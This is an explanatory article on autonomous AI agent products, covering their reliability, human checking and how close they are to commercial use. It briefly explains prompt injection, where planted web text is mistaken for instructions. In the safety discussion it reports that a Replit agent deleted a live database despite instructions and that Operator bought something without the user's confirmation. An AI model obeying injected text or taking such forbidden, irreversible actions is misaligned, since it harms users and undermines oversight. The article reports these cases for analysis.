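# Commercial readiness and deployment pace of autonomous AI agent products

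## What an autonomous agent product is, and what being ready for sale means

An autonomous AI agent product is software that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each step. A customer might ask it to reconcile a month's accounts, fix a bug in a program, or book a trip. OpenAI released one of its first agents in January 2025, and Google, Anthropic and Meta have also offered agents.

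The commercial record is mixed. In May 2026 Google closed Project Mariner, an agent that browsed the web for its user. In December 2026 OpenAI opened dots, agents that keep working while their owner is away, to customers on its $20-a-month plan. Any estimate of how soon agents will be widely used depends on reliability, cost, security and demand, and on how "agent" and "ready" are defined. Companies and journalists use both words loosely.

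### Assistants and agents

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined agents in January 2025 as AI systems that "can do work for you independently". Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, quoted the definition and called the term "notoriously vague". The word "independently" is a problem because Operator, the product Altman was announcing, handed control back to the user for logins and payment details. A more reliable definition is based on who takes the actions.

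An assistant is an AI product that answers one request at a time and leaves any action to the user. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to reach a given goal. A tool is anything the system can operate, such as a web browser, a command line or a connection to an email account.

Asked to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon, an assistant lists flights and hotels and leaves the user to book them. An agent opens the travel sites itself, compares fares, checks the times against the user's calendar, fills in the passenger's details and pays. Google's Mariner could book travel on sites such as Expedia, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists planning and booking travel among the uses of ChatGPT agent, the product that absorbed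 Operator. Both companies designed their agents to ask before buying anything, so in practice the agents have paid only after the user agreed.

Companies do not follow the distinction between agents and assistants in their marketing. OpenAI introduced dots as "always-on agents" in September 2026 and was calling them "proactive personal assistants" by December. Dots act on the user's behalf, so they are agents under either name.

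### The loop every agent runs

Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* describes that agent's work as observing, planning and acting. Every agent runs the same cycle. The AI model takes as input the goal, the record of what it has done so far, and whatever is now on the screen or in the file. It then chooses an action, which the software around the model carries out by calling a tool. The result is added to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model determines that the goal is met, gets stuck, or reaches a point where it needs permission.

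In the Lisbon case, the agent might use its first turn to fetch the conference dates from the calendar and its second to search for flights on those dates. On the third turn, it opens the cheapest result and finds that the flight lands after the opening session, so on the fourth it goes back to the list. The agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far, whereas an ordinary automated script follows a sequence written in advance and would have bought the late flight.

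At each step, ChatGPT agent could use a visual browser, a simpler text browser, a terminal for running commands, or direct connections to other programs. In OpenAI's example, the agent opens a page in one of the browsers, downloads a file, alters it with a command in the terminal, and views the output in the visual browser.

Many of the commercial limits on agents follow from this design. Each turn starts from the result of the last, so an early misreading, such as the wrong month, carries through every later turn. Each turn also uses computing power, which costs money. And because the agent must read the content it encounters, a stranger can plant text on a web page that the agent may mistake for instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

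### Browser agents, text-based agents and always-on agents

A browser agent uses a screen as a person does. It takes a screenshot, finds the buttons, menus and text fields, then clicks, scrolls and types. Operator and Mariner both worked this way. OpenAI explained the advantage in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025): the agent doesn't need an API, which is a direct connection between programs. Most online shops and booking sites are built for human visitors, so an agent that can use a screen can in principle use any of them. Android Authority noted that processing the images takes a lot of computing, and that the agents are slow and sometimes select the wrong thing.

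A text-based agent works through files, typed commands and APIs instead of a screen. Prominent examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both made for writing software. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), applies much the same method to office tasks. Plugins connect it to email, calendars, shared drives and customer records, and it can work on a project for hours, producing spreadsheets, slides and documents. Users can see the difference in speed between the two methods. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, found that when a dot wrote in Google Docs through its browser, the edits "practically crawl in", while documents in OpenAI's own editor had no such lag.

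An always-on agent keeps running between requests and can start work unprompted. OpenAI's Dots are one example. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps working when the owner's laptop is shut. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot detected this, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. When a dot has no assigned task and looks for ways to help, OpenAI makes its connections read-only, so it cannot send a message or change a file. Meta's Muse and OpenClaw are similar products. Search Engine Journal's *Why New Google-Agent May Be A Pivot Related To OpenClaw Trend* describes OpenClaw as a personal agent that people can run from their own laptop with whichever AI model they prefer.

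One product can fall under several headings, because "browser" and "text-based" describe how an agent acts, while "always-on" describes when it acts. ChatGPT Work, for example, mostly uses files and plugins, but it can also operate desktop programs by clicking and run scheduled jobs while the user is away.

### What "ready" means

An agent that can do a job is not necessarily ready for sale. The most exact treatment of this gap is *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services for AI. The researchers ask whether an agent can reach a required level of reliability on one particular kind of work, with an acceptable amount of human oversight and at a tolerable cost. Oversight here means that people or fixed rules check, approve and correct the agent's work.

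Their framework is for an organisation that has already decided it wants the work done. A seller cannot assume that, so the definition of commercial readiness must also include demand. An agent is commercially ready for a given job when it is as reliable as the job requires, needs no more oversight than the buyer will tolerate, costs less than the result is worth, and has buyers who want it.

The first three conditions trade off against one another, and in the simplest arrangement the trade is easy to write down. The agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. The firm accepts results above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Let *c* be the share of cases the firm accepts unchecked, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of checked cases that come out right. Let *m* be the cost of running the agent on a case and *p* the extra cost of a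 human check. Then

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

cost per case = *m* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

Whether an agent is ready depends on the job. Suppose, as an invented example, that the firm accepts 70% of results unchecked and has a person check the rest. If 90% of the unchecked results and 95% of the checked ones are right, overall reliability is 91.5%. If a run costs $1 and a check costs $20, the average case costs $7. This agent is ready for a job that needs 90% reliability and yields a result worth $10, but not if the result is worth only $5. It is also not ready for a job that needs 99% reliability, and more checking would not be enough, because checking every case would only raise reliability to 95%.

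Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audit cases. In each case the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gave a verdict with a stated confidence. The researchers chose the confidence threshold on one set of cases, then tested it unchanged on cases they had held back. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, a difference of 96 files per thousand for a clinician to read. This is probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

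These numbers are good evidence that accuracy alone does not determine whether a system is ready, but they give no reason to think either system is fit for a hospital. A target of 76% is low for clinical work, and the calculation assumes a success rate for the human reviewers.

The same unevenness from job to job appears within a single product. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) offered the agent for filling in forms and ordering groceries, but said that it struggled with slideshows and calendars and had been trained to decline banking transactions. Readiness depends as much on the stakes of a job as on its difficulty. An agent that moves money has to be right nearly every time, while one that sorts an inbox can occasionally misfile a message without much harm.

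Customers must also want what the agent does. When Operator launched, Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) observed that every demonstration involved something already easy to do without an agent, such as buying concert tickets. An agent that did such errands perfectly could still have few buyers, because it would save them little trouble.

### Demonstration, limited release, general sale and wide use

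News reports about agents often fail to distinguish four stages. In a demonstration, the developer shows that the agent can do a task under conditions the developer chose. In a limited release, only some people can use it, such as invited testers, residents of one country, or subscribers to the most expensive plan. General sale means that ordinary customers can buy it at an ordinary price. Wide use means that a large share of the people or firms who could benefit from it use it regularly.

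Mariner stayed near the beginning of this path. Albergotti (2024) saw it at Google's headquarters on 11 December 2024, when only the company's trusted testers could try it. In the announcement, Pichai's *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Google reported a record 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of complete tasks on real websites, but conceded that the agent was "not always accurate and slow". Google later included it in the paid AI Ultra plan for American subscribers while still calling it a research prototype. Google closed it on 4 May 2026, according to a company notice quoted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026).

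Operator moved further after starting on 23 January 2025 as a "research preview" for Americans on the $200-a-month Pro plan. Less than six months later, OpenAI made it part of ChatGPT agent, which was also available on the cheaper Plus and Team plans. Pro users could send 400 messages a month, and Plus and Team users could send 40. According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), Enterprise and Edu customers had access to the agent by 8 August.

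Dots took nine weeks to go from a limited release to worldwide availability on OpenAI's $20 Plus plan. OpenAI published *Introducing dots* on 29 September 2026, and access began with the Pro plan, by then $100 a month, and one business plan. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that starting small would help OpenAI learn how people used it. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI tried dots with selected Plus subscribers in November. OpenAI announced the worldwide Plus release on 2 December in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* and credited more efficient models. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI often starts with its more expensive plans and had done so with Codex, so a limited release is not in itself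 a sign of trouble.

A launch also doesn't show that a product is ready. Shipper tested dots for several days before they went on sale and came to prefer using his dot to starting new tasks in Codex. But he still judged it "too buggy for me to recommend now" because it dropped messages and had trouble with permissions, and he advised most readers to wait a week or two. OpenAI says it spent the following two months making dots more reliable, which is plausible, but this is the seller's own account.

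The gap between general sale and wide use is harder to see, because a product can become available overnight but people take longer to change their habits. On 9 July 2026 ChatGPT Work became available in the desktop app on every plan, including the free one, but that didn't show how many people would use it. On the same day OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly users of Codex, over a million of them using it for work outside software development. Whether 5 million is a lot depends on how many people could benefit, which nobody has established.

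The table gives the main products in rough order of appearance.

| Product | Type | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mariner (Google) | Browser | Shown 11 December 2024; closed 4 May 2026 | Albergotti; APH Networks |
| Operator (OpenAI) | Browser | Limited release 23 January 2025; merged into ChatGPT agent 17 July 2025 | OpenAI |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Text-based | Launched May 2025 | Forlini |
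| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Browser and text-based | Pro, Plus and Team plans 17 July 2025; Enterprise and Edu by 8 August 2025 | OpenAI |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Text-based | Already popular by May 2026 | Android Authority |
| OpenClaw | Always-on | Already popular by May 2026 | Android Authority |
| ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | Mainly text-based | Launched 9 July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Muse (Meta) | Always-on | Released in the US 8 September 2026 | Riley |
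| dots (OpenAI) | Always-on | Limited release 29 September 2026; Plus plan worldwide 2 December 2026 | OpenAI; OpenAI |

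## Reliability: how small errors add up over a long task

An agent that reconciles a month's accounts may take fifty steps or more, and it can make a mistake on any of them. Even when mistakes are rare, the chance of finishing without one falls as the task gets longer. Which jobs an agent can do without a person watching depends largely on how fast that chance falls.

### Fifty steps at 99%

Let *p* be the per-step success rate, the chance that an agent completes one step of a task correctly. Suppose that the task has *n* steps, that a mistake on any of them ruins the result, and that the steps are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't change the odds on the next. The chance of getting the first two steps right is then *p* × *p*, the chance of getting the first three right is *p* × *p* × *p*, and so on until

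chance of completing the task = *p*^*n*

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of completing a 50-step task. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right (0.9^(1/50)), which means making roughly one mistake every 475 steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
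| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

When mistakes are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can manage at the same overall reliability. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would take the agent from 50 steps to 500 with the same 61% chance of success, even though the gain looks trivial on an accuracy chart. By the same arithmetic, a product that nearly always works in a ten-step demonstration can fail most of the time on a customer's 200-step job.

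### Errors that cluster and errors that agents repair

Real agents violate the formula's assumptions, the first of which is that errors at different steps are independent. Imagine 100 tasks of 50 steps each, with 50 mistakes among the 5,000 steps. If the mistakes fall at random, about 61 tasks succeed. If one misreading at the start of a task causes all 50, the other 99 tasks succeed. The per-step success rate is 99% in both cases. Early misreadings often do carry through a task, so *p*^*n* tends to underestimate the success rate when *p* is an average over all steps.

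Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* that failures also cluster by type. The researchers, at the data company Surge AI, gave models 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated online shop for computer parts. An AI judge, using detailed rubrics written by people, counted a task as a success only if the final answer or action was correct. The best model in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

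Weaker models mostly failed at planning and using tools. When searching for customers at the gold loyalty level, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID. Stronger models mostly failed at common sense. GPT-5 had to find tickets that belonged under "returns". It retrieved a message from a parent who wanted a refund for a child's purchase and mentioned that the package had arrived, but it didn't classify the message as a return. The agent had retrieved everything it needed, so counting steps wouldn't have predicted the failure, and it would probably make the same mistake on the next similar ticket.

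An agent can also make a mistake and still finish the job. In another of the shop's tasks, the customer asked about the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing, and reported that the shop didn't carry the graphics cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead.

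If an agent errs with probability *e* on each step and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 1 − *e* × (1 − *r*). With a 1% error rate and four in five errors repaired, that rate is 99.8%, and the chance of completing 50 steps is 90%, up from 61% without repair. But an agent can repair an error only if there is some sign of it. An empty search result is a sign, while a report on the wrong month can look correct. Even an error the agent notices may be impossible to undo, such as a payment to the wrong account.

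### Eight successes in a row

The same agent can complete a task today and fail it tomorrow. Researchers score repeated attempts in two ways, with confusingly similar names. The first, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^*k*, is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

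pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

For an agent with an 80% success rate and eight independent attempts, a seller could truthfully quote either a pass@8 above 99.999% (the chance that at least one attempt succeeds) or a pass^8 of about 17% (the chance that all eight succeed).

A buyer usually cares about pass^*k*. A high pass@*k* is useful to someone who can easily pick out a good attempt and discard the bad ones, for example by running an automatic test on a piece of code. But a firm that lets an agent handle refunds gets one attempt per customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. Customers who discover the difference will feel cheated, and the airline may be legally liable.

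The 17% figure holds only if every task has the same 80% chance of success. An agent that always succeeded on 80% of tasks and always failed on the other 20% would have the same average, but its pass^8 would be 80%. It would also be much easier to use, because the firm could learn which tasks not to give it.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, includes a real case between these extremes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had an even chance on each attempt at a mixed task, it would succeed on half of all attempts and complete about a third of the tasks eight times in a row. Raising the 50% average to the eighth power would give 0.4%.

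### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton first released their paper in February 2026, and the current version covers models up to the middle of the year. They took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car making, where engineers ask how a system fails as well as how often. They used it to define four dimensions of reliability and twelve measures.

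| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats or tool names change, and when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two (the Brier score) |
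| Safety | How many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)^2 for each task, averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all of them fail, and 0.04 if three succeed. Each robustness measure is accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left safety out of the average because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

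The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from GAIA, 165 problems that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each request five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked the agents to rate their own confidence after finishing.

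Accuracy rose substantially over about two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed on one run a task that they had solved on another. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a problem. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the user rephrased the request.

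The calibration of the models' confidence ratings improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Weak discrimination limits what a firm can gain from the confidence threshold that Chatrath and colleagues tested. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every result is perfectly calibrated if 70% of its results are correct, but the firm can't use those ratings to decide which results to check.

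On safety, the newest models broke far fewer of the customer-service rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. An AI judge scored the models on a small set of tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about very rare failures, which have already happened in commercial use. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator made without the user's confirmation, although OpenAI had designed it to ask first.

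The trend in overall reliability is flat partly because of how reliability is scored. Most models already scored near the maximum for coping with broken tools and changed formats, so those measures had little room to rise. The consistency score can also fall when a model improves. If a model goes from solving a task in none of five attempts to solving it in two, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, even though its pass@5 has improved.

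Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy. This seems right. Models will probably become more reliable as they improve, but a firm buying an agent now can't infer its consistency from its accuracy. The firm has to run the same jobs several times and compare the results.

### Time horizons

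Counting steps is a poor way to compare agents, because two agents may take very different numbers of steps to do the same task. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which METR expects it to succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

To find these figures, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it estimates the time instead. The agent then attempts each task several times independently, and an attempt succeeds if it passes an automatic check. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

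A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent can work. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human testers start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an employee's day. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because an error in one doesn't spoil the next.

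METR (2026) sets out the curve in an analysis of its own method. With *t* for the human time a task takes and *h* for the 50% horizon,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Minutes then take the place of steps in *p*^*n*, and the chance of success halves each time the task grows by another *h*:

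chance of success = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

At an 80% success rate, *t* = *h* × log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or about 0.32 × *h*. At 99%, *t* is about 0.0145 × *h*. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time should therefore complete tasks of about 3.2 hours 80% of the time, but should reach 99% only on tasks of less than nine minutes.

Published time horizons shrink faster than Ord's model predicts as the required success rate rises. METR results quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.18. Ord's model would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, a ratio of roughly 0.1.

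One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If GPT-5 always fails a third of two-hour tasks and always succeeds on another third, no single failure rate describes all two-hour tasks. Hard tasks lower the success rate even at short lengths, and easy tasks keep it from falling to zero at long lengths.

Another reason is METR's choice of curve, which implies near-certain success on very short tasks. Agents sometimes fail these tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better results, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

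Fitting other reasonable curves to recent models lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would rise to about 0.3, almost exactly what Ord's model gives. METR doesn't claim that any one curve produces both changes, however. METR also tried a more flexible curve that includes Ord's as a special case, and it predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the usual one. The evidence is therefore compatible with a constant failure rate but doesn't establish one.

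The choice matters most at the high reliability that many buyers need. For GPT-5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while METR's curve, drawn through the two published figures, gives about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Horizons in late 2026

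By early 2026 the best agents were nearly too capable for METR's tests to measure. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. In May METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

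On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, but METR's headline figures are normally for 50%. If that holds here, and a working week is 40 hours, Ord's model predicts that GPT-6 Astra would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% task lengths is instead the one measured for GPT-5, the 80% length would be about 7 hours.

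These figures also suggest roughly how long it would take to get from an agent that succeeds half the time to one that a firm could leave unsupervised. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would take about 22 months to go from 50% to 99% on tasks of a given length. With METR's curve and GPT-5's figures, they would take about 29 months. Both estimates assume that the trend continues and that the relation between reliability and task length stays the same. METR considers the second assumption likely because the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together.

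The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

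However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid early growth in time horizons.

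### From test tasks to real work

These horizons come mainly from tasks that a computer can score. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the scoring included the quality of the whole result.

The November update included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, but none produced a design that METR's own researchers considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible explanation is that developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. Such training is much harder where success is vague or takes months to appear, as in much office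 work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous even inside the AI companies. Naam compared horizons projected from METR's results with OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI. For the same models, the projected 80% horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam projected an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

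The multiples are probably too high. Naam estimated the long horizons in the comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to rank models. METR didn't measure them. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as given, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind the request is wrong. If a fifth of the tasks were like this, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80%. Naam answers this objection in his list. Still, a buyer's work has missing files and bad ideas too, so the internal figures are probably closer to what a customer would experience than the projections are.

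Epoch AI ran a more direct test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It gave six models real tasks from its own work and judged them by the standard it expects of an employee. None of the six met that standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index. One employer's tasks can't represent the whole market, and the standard is demanding. A draft below that standard may still be worth paying for if someone can correct it quickly.

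## Human checking: how firms use agents that still make mistakes

Firms in finance, healthcare and customer service already use agents, although the people who build them name reliability as their biggest problem. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) call this a paradox and offer the explanation that firms limit what an agent may do and have people check its work, so it can be useful even if nobody would trust it to work alone.

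### How builders limited their agents in 2025

Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in use or on trial, across 26 fields. When asked for their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

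Among the 60 respondents who answered this question, 68% had agents that ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% had agents that ran fewer than five. Short runs leave less room for errors to build up, and a person can catch an early misreading before it affects later steps.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each stage but can't change the sequence. Such an agent has much less freedom than one of OpenAI's dots, and many of these systems are closer to ordinary automation than the word "agent" suggests.

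Other restrictions limited the damage from a mistake. One team's agent investigates faults in live computer systems with read-only access, so it can write a bug report for the engineers but can't change the system. Teams whose agents could make changes ran them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and applied rule-based checks before any change reached the live system. Teams also tended to release agents to their own staff first, because a mistake there does less harm and a colleague is at hand to notice it. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%.

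Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% had people check the results and 52% used an AI model as a judge. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% includes anyone who used human checks at all, although the paper describes this group as depending "primarily" on people. Every interviewed team with an AI judge also used human review. Two of these teams sent experts the low-confidence results and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

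Checking slows the work down, but two-thirds of respondents accepted response times of minutes or longer. Interviewed teams said that agents taking minutes were still about ten times faster than people.

The sample leaves out failed projects because the researchers kept only systems in use or on trial. They recruited partly through their own contacts and through events at Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They spoke to builders rather than the employees who do the checking. The study therefore shows what surviving projects had in common, but it can't show that the limits are why they survived.

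*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) used AI models, with human review, to analyse 138 conference talks from September 2024 to September 2025. Speakers described several agent projects that failed because they didn't fit a business need well, a problem that checking would not solve. Teams whose users had lost confidence because of delays and errors turned to staged rollouts, in which they started the agent on simple tasks, tested it thoroughly, and gave it more freedom as results came in from real use. The paper doesn't count the failures, and conference speakers usually have a success to present, so abandoned projects are probably more common than the talks suggest.

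### Signs of change in 2026

The nearest counterpart for 2026 is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls, which are individual actions by its customers' agents, and had its model Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

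The 73% isn't comparable to the 74% in the 2025 survey because Anthropic counted actions rather than systems, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Claude also couldn't see any checking that happened outside the agent, so the share of actions with human involvement may have been higher than 73%.

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

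Human involvement was also less common on harder work. On Anthropic's programming interface, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Errors can build up most in long, complex tasks, but these tasks also have so many steps that approving each one is impractical.

### Calculating how much checking an agent needs

The READY framework from Chatrath and colleagues gives firms a four-step way to decide how much checking is enough. The researchers applied it to their 750 clinical audits.

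First, the firm defines the work and what counts as success. In the audits, the agent had to choose one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. It succeeded if its verdict matched the reference answer.

Second, the firm lists the oversight policies it is willing to consider, which here were different confidence thresholds. Any review came after the agent had finished, so the researchers could run it once and apply each threshold to the saved results. If people could step in partway through, each policy would need new runs, because a correction changes what the agent does next.

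Third, the firm picks the cheapest policy that meets its reliability target, which is the one that sends the fewest cases to a person if every review costs the same. The researchers chose thresholds using half of the cases. A threshold tends to perform better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones, so they required reliability five percentage points above the target, such as 81% for a target of 76%.

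Finally, the firm tests the chosen policy on the held-back cases. The policy passes only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval reaches the target, so that a poor system is unlikely to pass by luck.

The table shows six of the 16 systems at the 76% target. The last column gives the lowest success rate among human reviewers at which each system would still pass.

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases reviewed | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Reviewer success needed |
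|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Failed at any rate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

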